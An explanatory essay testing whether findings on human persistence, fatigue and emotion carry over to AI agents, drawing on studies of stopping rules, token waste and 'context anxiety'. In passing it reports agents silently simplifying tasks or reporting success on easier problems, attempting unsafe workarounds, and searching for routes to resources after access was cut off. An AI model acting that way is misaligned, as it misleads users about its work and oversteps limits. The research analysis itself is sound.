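# Human persistence and AI agent persistence: where the analogy fails

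## What the analogy claims and how to test it

Persistence means continuing to work on a task after setbacks when stopping is possible. Psychologists trace both persistence and quitting in people to causes such as fatigue, the effort required, emotion, identity and the wish to justify past choices. AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks in many small steps, sometimes abandon a problem after one failed attempt and sometimes repeat a failing attempt until the budget runs out. Users often describe these agents as they would a colleague, calling them lazy, stubborn or discouraged.

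If those words are accurate, we should be able to use findings about human quitting to predict what agents do, and remedies that help people should help agents. If they are only a convenient shorthand, some of these predictions will be wrong, and it would be useful to know which.

The definition excludes some behaviour that looks like persistence. An agent that works for ten hours without a setback has not persisted. An agent whose software restarts it every time it stops has not persisted either. An agent that drops the assigned problem, solves an easier one and reports success has quit, however many steps it took. Here, "quit" and "give up" describe only behaviour, not its causes.

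Persistence in this sense can be a fault as easily as a virtue. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes two errors. In premature handoff, the agent stops before it has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover. In over-persistence, it keeps using its budget or attempts unsafe workarounds after the evidence shows that it needs outside help.

### How an agent runs, and how it stops

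An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a search engine or a command line. The AI company Anthropic defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop step by step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it text containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the text and sends everything back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

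The harness is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs the tools and decides when to call it again. The transcript is the running record of actions and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. This matters for persistence because either one can keep a run going or end it. The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Transcripts grow with every step, and when a long run approaches that limit, Codex replaces the transcript with a shorter substitute in a procedure called compaction.

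Two features of this loop bear on the analogy. The first is that an agent of this type has no separate act of giving up. It stops when the model produces a message instead of a tool request. That message might be a finished answer, an admission of failure or, as Bolin notes, a question to the user. Asking "Shall I continue?" therefore ends the run just as saying the task is impossible does.

Codex's requests are also stateless, meaning that only the text sent with each call to the model carries over from the previous one. Any difference between an agent's third step and its three-hundredth must therefore come from the transcript or the harness, the software that runs the model. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay constant throughout the run. A person in the tenth hour of work has a body and a mood that the previous nine hours have altered. Any counterpart in an agent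 must be in the transcript, the harness or the weights.

The weights come from training, usually in stages. A model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. This can produce a tendency to carry on or to stop early, even if no one writes an instruction about when to quit.

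### The analogy as an argument

Written out, the reasoning from people to agents runs like this:

1. People who persist, and people who quit, show certain patterns.
2. Agents persist and quit too.
3. So agents will show those patterns.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that whatever produces persistence in agents behaves like whatever produces it in people. Popular commentators tend to assume that premise, or its denial, without saying so.

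Many people see AI agents as tireless. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, wrote that in a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80 percent of his code by hand to leaving about 80 percent to agents. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he was most impressed that agents never get tired or demoralized and keep going on problems where a human would have given up long before. The same month, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* on a post by Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, that drew more than six million views. Truell said a swarm of agents had built a web browser that "kind of works" while running uninterrupted for a week.

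Andreas Påhlsson-Notini argued the opposite in an April 2026 essay, *Less human AI agents, please*. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted its central passage, where Påhlsson-Notini argues that agents are already "too human" in a banal and frustrating way because they lack stringency, patience and focus. He writes that they drift towards the familiar when a task is awkward and "start negotiating with reality" when given hard constraints. *AI & Humans*, published on Schneier on Security, takes a milder version of this view, calling the technology "remarkably human in its behavior", even more so when groups of agents have to cooperate.

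These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Karpathy was describing how long agents keep trying, while Påhlsson-Notini was describing what they try. An agent can work for hours on a version of the task that it has simplified without saying so. Karpathy also complained that models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, which fits this reading. The week-long browser run is weaker evidence of tirelessness than its length suggests, because it shows how long the whole system ran but not how often any one agent met a setback or whether that agent could have stopped. A harness that calls the model again whenever it stops would produce a run of the same length.

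The disagreement is over causes. The phrase "never tired or demoralized" implies that two human causes are absent in agents. Påhlsson-Notini says the flaws show the agents' "human origin". His argument is the better one because it offers a mechanism, which is that models learn from human writing and so might pick up human habits along with the language. He may well be right in places. But a habit learned from text would depend on whether the transcript resembles passages in which people gave up, and that could differ from the conditions that make a person give up. Even Karpathy has compared agents to people. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one should think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern".

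The results in FutureSearch's *Deep Research* (2025) count against treating persistence as a fixed trait of an agent, which both the tireless view and the "too human" view come close to doing. It tested OpenAI's and Perplexity's web research agents on questions with known answers. One question asked for the original source of a claim about a shortage of cybersecurity workers. OpenAI's agent failed to read an interactive map, stopped, and gave the claim itself as its own source, while Perplexity's agent kept going and found the right company. But on a question about excess deaths in Britain, the same Perplexity agent ran variants of one search query six times, found the same four or five pages each time, and failed. FutureSearch thought both failures unlike anything a person would do, but it ran no human comparison, and the products date from early 2025.

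### Three levels of likeness

Distinguishing three levels of similarity between a person and an agent clears up much of the confusion. They show the same behaviour if they do the same thing in the same situation, such as quitting after about five failures. They share the same calculation if the factors that ought to matter, such as the value of success and the time and resources another try takes, affect their quitting in the same way, so that one formula fits both. They share the same driver if the same cause produces the behaviour in both.

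Similar behaviour does not establish a similar cause. Anthropic says that language models, "like humans", lose focus or become confused at a certain point. As the text in the context window grows, they become less able to recall information from it. Anthropic explains this entirely by the models' architecture and training. The standard architecture relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, which makes n² relationships for n tokens, and the model's ability to capture them weakens as n rises. Training texts are also mostly short, so models have had less training on connections that span a long text.

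People who work too long without a break lose focus, and a night's sleep restores it. The loss of focus carries over to agents quite well, because a long run fills the context window and a full window degrades recall. Rest does not help an agent, though, because a stateless call starts from the transcript, and a pause leaves the transcript unchanged. The agent needs a different remedy, such as compaction, which shortens the transcript.

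More generally, a psychological finding links a condition to a behaviour, and it holds because something in people responds to that condition. The finding will hold for agents only if they contain the same driver or a substitute, meaning something different that responds to the same conditions in the same direction. A filling context window is a partial substitute for mental fatigue, since both build up with hours worked but rest reduces only fatigue. Findings that transfer through a substitute therefore transfer only in part, and researchers can find the limits by listing the conditions that change the human behaviour and testing them on agents one at a time.

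In familiar conditions, it is often enough for practical purposes to know that agents act like people, without knowing what drives their behavior. The drivers matter when someone changes the conditions, which is when predictions are most useful. For example, a manager who reads that an agent "lost focus" and schedules a break is assuming, knowingly or not, that the lapse has the same driver as a person's.

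### A stopping rule

A yardstick is needed for the middle level, the calculation. A stopping rule is whatever decides, at each step, whether to continue or quit. A simple one needs four quantities:

- V, the value of solving the task
- c, the cost of each try
- s, the belief before the first try that the task is solvable at all
- λ, the chance that a single try succeeds if the task is solvable

Failures are evidence. If the task is solvable, the chance of seeing n failures in a row is (1−λ)^n. If it is unsolvable, n failures are certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these:

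belief after n failures = s(1−λ)^n / [s(1−λ)^n + 1 − s]

The chance that the next try succeeds is this belief times λ, and multiplying by V gives what the try is worth on average. So the rule is to continue while

belief × λ × V > c

Considering only the next try is enough. Each failure lowers the belief, so if the next try is not worth making, no later one will be.

Take s = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and V = 100. Before any attempt the next try is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, and it loses value with each failure:

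| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Average worth of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.9 |

If each try costs 5, the rule stops after 5 failures. If each try costs 0.1, it stops after 24, by which time the belief has fallen below half a percent. A cost fifty times smaller therefore allows not quite five times as many tries. If the cost is exactly zero, the rule never stops, because the belief keeps shrinking without reaching zero and any chance of success, however small, justifies another try.

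The rule also never leads to quitting if the cost is put back at 5 and s = 1, meaning the task is certain to be solvable. The belief then stays at 1 after every failure, and every try is worth 20. Free tries and complete certainty thus produce the same endless run for different reasons. People seldom have either, since their effort is usually not free and experience gives them doubts. Agents might have both, and training could set s and c at these extremes, for instance by offering only solvable tasks and putting no penalty on steps.

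The rule describes behaviour. It doesn't require a person or model to hold a number for s or multiply anything, and c is whatever acts as a cost in the behaviour. (The user pays for an agent's computing, and that bill need not influence the agent at all.) A harness that ends every run after five failures matches the first case exactly, though it has no beliefs and doesn't do the rule's calculation. The difference shows when the stakes change. If V doubles to 200, the rule continues to 9 failures, while the harness still stops at 5.

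The rule also makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for agents. It holds λ constant, but an agent that learns from its errors should become more likely to succeed with each try, which justifies more persistence than the formula allows. It also counts every repeat as a new try, which can justify too much persistence. In a run of six near-identical searches like those in the FutureSearch test, the searches after the first have almost no chance of success and provide little evidence about whether another method would work.

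*A Theoretical Model for Grit in Pursuing Ambitious Ends* (2025) offers another model of rational persistence. Psychologists measure grit as sustained effort and interest in long-term goals. The paper models it as willingness to tolerate discomfort, in a setting where an option can yield more the longer one works at it. Decision-makers who tolerate more discomfort can explore for longer, and financial support also lengthens their exploration. In the stopping rule, tolerance for discomfort resembles a lower c, so a gritty person and an indifferent machine could make the same large number of attempts.

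### Telling the causes apart

*When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, by Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, tested how well people follow a rational stopping rule. The study recruited 3,632 participants online and gave each of them 100 button presses. Each button had its own hidden probability of paying a point, worth one cent, on each press. Participants could swap the current button for a new one for free at any time, but could never go back. This setting differs from the one above because staying with a button means giving up the chance to find a better one, and the best strategy depends on how many presses remain. That strategy is to leave any button with at least as many failures as successes and to keep any button that has never failed. For the rest, the choice depends on the presses remaining. A button with nine successes and one failure is worth leaving only if at least 1,385 presses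 remain, but one with nine successes and eight failures is worth leaving with as few as two.

People broadly followed the best strategy. At least 97 percent of the time, they stayed with a button that had never failed, and they tried between 7.7 and 10.7 buttons on average, depending on the condition, where the best strategy tries about nine. But they were slow to give up on poor buttons. When a button had failed two more times than it had succeeded, participants kept it in about half of cases, while the best strategy always drops it. On middling buttons, they were slightly more likely to leave as their presses ran out, when they should have been less likely to. If anything, these results understate the over-persistence, because the 242 people whom the researchers excluded included anyone who stuck with a button until its failures exceeded its successes by 20.

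The experiment could not establish why people were reluctant to swap. Swapping was free, so a fee cannot explain it. Sukhov and colleagues suggest optimism, sunk costs (resources already spent that no choice can recover) and insensitivity to the possible rewards of the alternatives, but leave the question to future work. If a controlled task with 3,632 people could not show why they persisted too long, a transcript of an agent trying the same thing forty times will not show why the agent did.

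The stopping rule shows why the ambiguity is hard to resolve. With V = 100 and λ = 0.2 as before, a decision-maker with even odds that the task is solvable and a cost of 0.1 per try quits after 24 failures. One who is 98.5 percent sure that it is solvable and has a cost of 5 per try also quits after 24. An observer who sees only the quitting point cannot tell whether a low cost per try or strong confidence explains the persistence. If the cost of every try rises by 5, the first quits after 5 failures and the second after 19, which reveals the difference between them. The same logic applies to fatigue, emotion or sunk costs. The test needs a condition that changes behaviour if the proposed driver is present and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

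Experiments on agents have begun to test the belief term directly. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated at each turn whether the task was still feasible, and the researchers tested a policy of ending the run when a model judged it impossible. Across models, the policy saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on runs that failed anyway, and it lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The estimates were therefore informative, but without the policy the agents kept working after judging the task impossible. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, found an even earlier signal. They trained simple linear classifiers, known as probes, on the numbers inside the network as it ran, and these predicted eventual failure from the first round of interaction.

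A probe shows that the network contains information about failure, which may reflect only the difficulty of the task. It does not show that the model uses this information as a belief, so it does not establish that the agents "knew" they would fail and carried on regardless, as a proud or desperate person might. Even if an agent did believe that success was very unlikely, continuing would not be irrational if it lost nothing by trying, since the rule with c = 0 continues at any belief above zero. One test is to add a penalty for each step that the agent's behaviour can respond to. If the signal feeds into stopping and only the penalty was missing, runs that look doomed should now end sooner than the rest. If the signal has no connection to stopping, the penalty might shorten all runs, but it would not shorten the doomed ones more than the others.

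Any such experiment has to separate the runs an agent ended voluntarily from those the harness cut off. In *Knowing When to Stop*, agents had at most 80 steps and could end a run by declaring the task complete or escalating to a human. The study separately flags runs that the harness cut off because the budget ran out or the model kept replying with text alone. How much longer an agent halted at step 80 would have continued is unknown, so averaging those runs with the voluntary stops would make the step limit look like a property of the agent.

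## Fatigue and the cost of effort

People who work at a hard task for long enough usually want to stop, even if the task is still worth finishing. The stopping rule can represent this tiredness as a cost per try, c, that rises as the work goes on. In the earlier example, with V = 100, λ = 0.2 and even odds that the task is solvable, a person following the rule quits after five failures if the cost stays at 5, but after three if it starts at 5 and rises by 1 with each failure.

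Psychologists disagree about why effort becomes harder to sustain over time. The causes they propose lead to different predictions about when someone will quit, and an AI agent might have a counterpart to one of these causes but not the others.

### Why people tire

One popular explanation is that self-control is a limited supply that effort uses up. Psychologists call the resulting state ego depletion, and they usually test for it by giving people two tasks in a row. If the first task demands self-control, people should do worse on the second. An early meta-analysis of many such experiments found a medium-sized effect. Later ones cast doubt on whether the effect exists and found signs of bias in the literature.

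That dispute led to *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016), in which 23 laboratories ran the same procedure on 2,141 people. The effect size was d = 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. At d = 0.04, a randomly chosen "depleted" person does worse than a randomly chosen rested one about 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

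Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested the effect again with 36 laboratories, 3,531 people and a choice of two procedures. They found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Their data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of about 0.30.

A smaller project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), did find an effect. Across 12 laboratories and 1,775 participants it was d = 0.10, rising to 0.16 after the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random. A small effect may therefore exist, but even 0.16 is far too small to explain why someone abandons a problem after an afternoon's work.

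The replications count against the theory that a brief effort drains a general pool of willpower, but they don't rule out fatigue itself. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found that the depletion effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue, so many of the others may not have worked hard enough to tire.

A rival explanation attributes the feeling of effort to opportunity cost rather than to a depleted supply. Kurzban, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, start from the fact that some mental processes, especially those that plan and direct attention, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them on one task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the next-best use. On their account, the unpleasant feeling of effort is how a person experiences this cost, and it pushes the person to withdraw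 attention from the current task. A student doing dull sums should therefore find it harder to continue next to a phone than in an empty room. Daw, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *The temporal dynamics of opportunity costs*, developed the idea into a formal account in which the brain tracks these costs over time, and both fatigue and boredom reflect them.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put the cost into an equation. Their subject is cognitive control, meaning whatever allows people to pursue a goal against distraction or habit. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word GREEN printed in red and must name the colour of the ink. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the ink takes control. People choose both what to direct control at and how intensely to apply it, and Shenhav and colleagues call that pair a control signal.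 Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. The value of an outcome includes the discounted value of what the person can do next, and the cost rises with the intensity of the signal. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal brain, estimates this quantity and picks the signal that maximises it.

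Suppose, as an invented example, that a person can work at low or high intensity on a task with a reward of either 10 or 20.

| Intensity | Chance of success | Cost | EVC if success pays 10 | EVC if success pays 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| High | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 13 |

At the lower pay, coasting is the better choice. Doubling the pay makes hard work worthwhile. If the task then turns out to be so difficult that the chance of success is only 0.02 with coasting and 0.1 with hard work, their values at the higher pay drop to −0.6 and −3, and leaving is the best choice. In this model, a person quits whenever every way of continuing is worth less than doing something else, even if they are not exhausted. Shenhav and colleagues list falling payoffs among the cues for switching tasks. They also cite experiments in which people gave up some reward to avoid mentally demanding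 work, as evidence that control has a cost of its own.

Neither model explains why the effort cost of a fixed task should be higher in the sixth hour than in the first, unless the task's payoff falls or the alternatives improve. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) looked for a biological reason in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions*. They had 40 people work on letter tasks for 6.25 hours. In one task, 24 participants compared each letter with the one shown three steps earlier, while the other 16 compared it with the previous letter. In the other task, participants switched between two rules, and the group of 24 switched 12 times as often. The groups differed only in how much cognitive control their tasks required.

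Between blocks, participants chose between a small reward and €50. Choosing the €50 meant a longer wait, a harder mental task afterwards, a harder session on an exercise bike, or a lower chance of winning a lottery. Wiehler and colleagues had set the small rewards so that everyone began the day choosing them about half the time.

Accuracy and reported tiredness, the two usual signs of fatigue, changed similarly in both groups. Accuracy stayed above 80 percent but fell slightly, and reported tiredness rose. Only the group doing hard work gradually shifted towards options with less waiting and less effort. Its lottery choices did not change, so the participants had not become more cautious in general.

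Brain scans suggested a cause for the change in choices. By the end of the day, glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, had built up more in the hard-work group's lateral prefrontal cortex, a region central to cognitive control, than in the same region of the easy-work group or in the visual cortex. Wiehler and colleagues infer that the brain has to clear the excess, which makes further control harder to exert. The behavioural result is stronger than the chemical one, because the build-up may have accompanied the change in choices without causing it, and 40 people is a small sample.

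The opportunity-cost account predicts that removing the alternatives to a task should reduce tiredness, while the metabolic account predicts that a tired person will go on choosing easy options until the brain has cleared the glutamate. Wiehler and colleagues argue against a purely opportunity-based view, saying that a brain able to work out that another activity is better would not need to produce a feeling of fatigue as well. This objection seems weak, since Kurzban and colleagues regard the feeling as the means by which the calculation changes behaviour. Wiehler and colleagues also object that in burnout and depression, fatigue stops people from enjoying the alternatives it is supposed to steer them towards, which is harder to answer.

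Wiehler and colleagues acknowledge that higher pay improves the performance of exhausted people, which fits effort becoming more costly better than it fits people losing the ability to perform. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* treats energy, opportunity and computational limits as compatible and adds a fourth, the weakening of the brain's effort-related units with use. It describes the question as unsettled.

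### What an agent pays for another try

An agent has nothing that corresponds to glutamate. Only the transcript carries over from one call to the next, so no substance builds up that makes the next step harder to compute, and no reserve runs down.

Opportunity cost is a little less clear. The company running the servers could use them for something else, and the customer could spend the money elsewhere. But those alternatives are open to the company and the customer, not to the model. In most runs the model has one assignment, and abandoning it would not free the model to do something better.

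By default, an agent behaves as if c in the stopping rule were zero for each further try. Developers can change this by penalising steps during training, and users can do so by stating a budget in the prompt.

The unnecessary text that agents produce suggests how they behave when effort doesn't tire them. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs of six leading models on customer service, software engineering and general tool-use tasks. They had another language model mark every passage that could be deleted without losing useful work, and it marked about 18 percent of output tokens. On more than 45 percent of tasks, one agent's unnecessary text was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task.

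The marked passages included repeated plans, second readings of unchanged files and polite padding, but the largest category was detours, explorations that looked reasonable at the time and led nowhere. Some detours are unavoidable in an unfamiliar environment. To check the other marked passages, Zeng and colleagues deleted restatements and padding from one model's reasoning while it worked. On a set of software tasks, this removed 41 percent of the reasoning, and the success rate went from 89.0 to 89.5 percent. On a set of general tool-use tasks, it removed 46 percent, and success fell from 65.0 to 62.3 percent. Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73 percent on the software tasks and 56 percent on the tool-use tasks.

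People waste effort too, and Zeng and colleagues traced some of the agents' waste to faulty harnesses, including three that caused repeated errors by starting the software tasks in the wrong programming environment. So the 18 percent does not prove that effort has no cost for agents. Their experiment with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is better evidence. They ran it on the same tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from "low" to "high" raised its success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 percent. Going from "high" to "max" used another 0.8 million tokens without measurable improvement, and 81 percent of the extra tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

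A person following Shenhav and colleagues' equation would have stopped increasing effort at "high", because the extra effort would have been a burden and brought no benefit. The model used the extra effort because the user had selected it. In the equation, the person doing the task weighs effort against reward, but here the user had to do that.

### Does a long run tire an agent?

Even if effort has no downside for an AI agent, its performance could still decline over a run in a way that resembles fatigue. The obvious cause would be poorer recall as the context window fills. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier experiments that kept a task's content fixed but varied the length or structure of the surrounding text. Accuracy fell substantially, and the models sometimes skipped necessary steps or ended their answers too soon.

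In those experiments, the researchers gave the models a long input at the start, and performance suffered on the first response. A person has to work to become tired, whereas a model's performance declines as soon as it receives a long document, even if it has done no earlier work.

The fatigue of Wiehler and colleagues' participants differs from the decline of a model with a very long input in its symptoms as well as its causes. People in the hard-work group stayed accurate but became less willing to choose options that required more effort or a longer wait. A model with a very long input loses accuracy, but the length of the text does not make further effort more burdensome for it. One could run their experiment on agents by preparing two transcripts of equal length, one of difficult work and one of easy work, and giving each to an agent that then chooses between a hard task and an easy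 one. If agents have something like human fatigue, the agent with the difficult transcript should choose the easy task more often. If length is what matters, both agents should choose it equally often.

Existing evidence on long runs gives little support to the idea that AI agents tire. If they did, their work should become sloppier towards the end. Zeng and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the length of a run and the share of it that was waste, which rose with length on some tasks and fell on others. In Kimi K3's reasoning, the only full reasoning they could inspect, the wasted share was mostly highest near the start and lower near the end. They also point out that waste lengthens a transcript, so where longer runs do contain a larger share of waste, the waste may be what made them longer.

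In another of their experiments, agents continued where a tired person would probably have stopped. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents often kept retrying installations and looking for other routes to resources they could no longer reach. Their output grew, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge considered each retry reasonable on its own. The 18 percent estimate therefore leaves out a good deal of pointless persistence.

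### Context anxiety

Some models write that they are running out of room, which is a better candidate for something like weariness. The software company Cognition coined the term "context anxiety" for changes it saw in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the model was close to its text limit. Researchers now use it for cases where a model writes that it is worried a task will exceed its limit, then stops early although room remains. The word "anxiety" describes what models write and do, without implying that they feel it.

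Igbinedion and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the behaviour with the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the solver must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 12 disks need 4,095. The puzzle is useful here because extra disks lengthen the solution without changing the method, so a model that can solve it for 5 disks has a method that in principle also works for 10.

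Igbinedion and colleagues gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes from 2 to 12 disks and required them to write out every move. Technical errors removed a few responses, leaving 1,585. Language-model judges then checked each model's reasoning for claims that the full answer would be too long to write. When a model made such a claim and gave up on the puzzle, the researchers attributed the failure to context anxiety. When it attempted the puzzle and got it wrong, they attributed the failure to a lack of ability.

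| Model | Failures due to giving up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

The six models differ so much in persistence that it makes little sense to generalize about "AI". Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever gave up and still had the lowest accuracy, so willingness to try does not guarantee success. All six have since been superseded, so the exact shares are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

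Some of the refusals may have been correct. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that writing a move takes the Claude models about 25 tokens, and the models' output limit was 64,000 tokens. At that rate, the 12-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens and exceed the limit, although the paper describes every puzzle as within the limits. It also reports a 2 percent success rate for Sonnet 4.5 at that size, so the 25-token estimate may be too high. But judging by Sonnet 3.7's accuracy at each size, the 12-disk puzzles made up only about 35 percent of its failures. Even if it was right to give up on all of those, giving up on shorter puzzles would still account for nearly 40 percent of its failures.

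The automatic panel used to detect context anxiety is another source of error. Three people who labelled 50 samples of reasoning agreed with one another only moderately, and the panel agreed with them slightly less. It flagged 21.2 percent of the samples that people considered free of context anxiety and missed 20 percent of the cases they found. False alarms alone could explain the low figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5, but not the high figures for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1.

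Igbinedion and colleagues trace the behaviour to bad estimates of length. After each answer, they asked the model how many tokens the answer had required. Models that had expressed context anxiety overestimated by about 24 percent, and the others underestimated by 19 percent. They propose that a model overestimates how long its answer will be, concludes that it won't fit, and stops.

That is plausible, but the measurement came too late to establish it. The prompt showed the model its finished solution and asked for a token count, so the answer measures how well the model counts tokens in a given text. The experiment did not capture the relevant estimate, which is the one implicit in the model's decision to stop.

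Context anxiety is more clearly linked to failure. Among answers from the same model to puzzles of the same size, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower where context anxiety appeared. Correct answers that contained it were also 54 percent longer, by about 2,300 tokens. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower where context anxiety appeared, but the correct answers containing it were shorter, so its effect on the amount of work seems to depend on the task.

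To see whether training could change the behaviour, Igbinedion and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to imitate the reasoning in correct Tower of Hanoi solutions that expressed no context anxiety. The solutions came from the model itself and from stronger models. The researchers excluded the final lists of moves from the training target so that the model would learn the approach rather than the answers. In one version, they trained on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested on 3, 5 and 7 disks. Detected context anxiety fell by roughly half at each size, from 5 to 2 percent at 3 disks, from 28 to 12 percent at 5, and from 63 to 34 percent at 7.

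The improvement in accuracy was much smaller. Out of 30 puzzles per size, the trained model solved two more than before at 5 disks and one more at 7 disks, where it still solved only 2. On the smallest path-finding grids, which were not in its training data, accuracy rose from 3.3 to 30 percent. Removing the solutions that expressed context anxiety mattered, because training on all correct solutions lowered accuracy on the 5-disk puzzles from 76.7 to 46.7 percent.

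The trained model also wrote up to 38,000 tokens on puzzles it got wrong. Igbinedion and colleagues count this as progress, since the model now reaches the limits of its ability before failing. For a user who pays by the token, the result is mixed, because the model now writes at length before failing on some puzzles it would have quit early.

### How this differs from being tired

Context anxiety would look much like a tired person deciding that a job is too big, but the two affect different terms in the stopping rule. Fatigue raises c, the cost of the next try. In context anxiety, a mistaken estimate of length lowers s, the belief that the task is solvable within the limits. Either can end the work after the same number of tries.

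Human tiredness requires earlier effort. In Wiehler and colleagues' study, participants' choices shifted only after a day of demanding work. A model, however, can stop in its first response to a new puzzle, before making any real attempt, because the solution would be long. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles, and earlier puzzles could not have tired them.

Telling a tired person that the job is shorter than it looks will not help much, but a model that quits over length might continue if the prompt states how many tokens the answer needs and how many the model has. Igbinedion and colleagues did not try this, and it would be a simple way to test their explanation. If models with accurate figures still gave up as often, a wrong estimate could not be the main cause.

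The closest human counterpart is probably a person who misjudges a deadline. Someone who believes that only ten minutes are left may hand in half an exam with an hour to go, even if they are not tired. Cognition's original observation fits this too, since its model changed its behaviour near a real limit. An agent can run out of room to write in its context window, but an agent near that limit is more like a worker short of time than one short of energy.

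### Agents that stop for other reasons

Agents also stop early for reasons other than text limits. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 800 runs in which agents carried out whole research projects, from forming a hypothesis to writing the report. They tested eight combinations of model and harness, including recent Claude, Gemini and Chinese models, and the runs averaged 92 steps. "Stopping early" is one of the 45 kinds of failure they identified. They group it with two others, fixing on small local improvements and clinging to a failed approach. Together, the three make up only about 3 percent of all the failures they recorded, so stopping early was far from the agents' main problem.

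In one case, an agent had to recover unknown physical quantities from data in six problems. Its score was the average over all six, measured relative to an existing reference method. After four rounds, the agent was ahead of the reference on four problems, slightly behind on one and far behind on the last, which concerned fluid flow through a porous material. The agent scored −12.1 on that problem, which pulled its average down to −2.03.

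The agent correctly identified this problem in its log as the dominant one, and had already raised its score from −56.5 in earlier rounds. After one more focused attempt at it failed, the agent concluded that the data did not allow anything better. It spent the rest of its budget on a problem where it was already ahead, raising that score from 0.38 to 0.79. The average rose from −2.03 to −1.96. Halving the deficit on the dominant problem would have raised the average by about 1.

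The agent dropped the most valuable part of its assignment after a single failed attempt, while it still had budget. This looks like the drift towards easy options among Wiehler and colleagues' tired participants, and it bears on the claim that agents never become discouraged. The agent also faced a real opportunity cost, because each attempt on one problem used budget it could have spent on another. Under the scoring rule, though, that cost should have kept it on the neglected problem.

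The reason recorded in the log is a belief that the data imposed a floor, rather than effort. One failure is weak evidence of a floor. In the earlier example, a first failure lowers the estimated probability that a task is solvable only from 0.50 to 0.44. The belief may have caused the switch or only accompanied it, and researchers can test this with agents in a way they cannot with people. They could start a new run with the same scores, code and data but without the long transcript. If the new agent also left the hard problem after one attempt, the hours of earlier work could not be the reason.

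## Frustration, despair and other emotions

The agent in that last case recorded that it left the hard problem because of a supposed floor in the data. A person who had spent several rounds on the problem might have left for the same reason, or because they were sick of it. Many psychologists think that being sick of a problem is useful because it gives people information about how the work is going and helps them abandon goals they won't reach. If so, an agent that, in Karpathy's words, never gets demoralized is missing something useful.

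### What feelings do for quitting

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier describe the pursuit of a goal as two feedback loops. The first compares a person's present state with the goal and prompts action to close the gap. The second measures how fast the gap is closing and compares that speed with the speed the person needs or expects. Feeling comes from the second loop:

feeling = actual rate of progress − expected rate of progress

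A student who has written only two chapters of a ten-chapter thesis should therefore be cheerful if they planned to finish a chapter every two weeks and are finishing one every week. A student who has written nine chapters but hasn't added a page in a month should be miserable, despite being much closer to the end.

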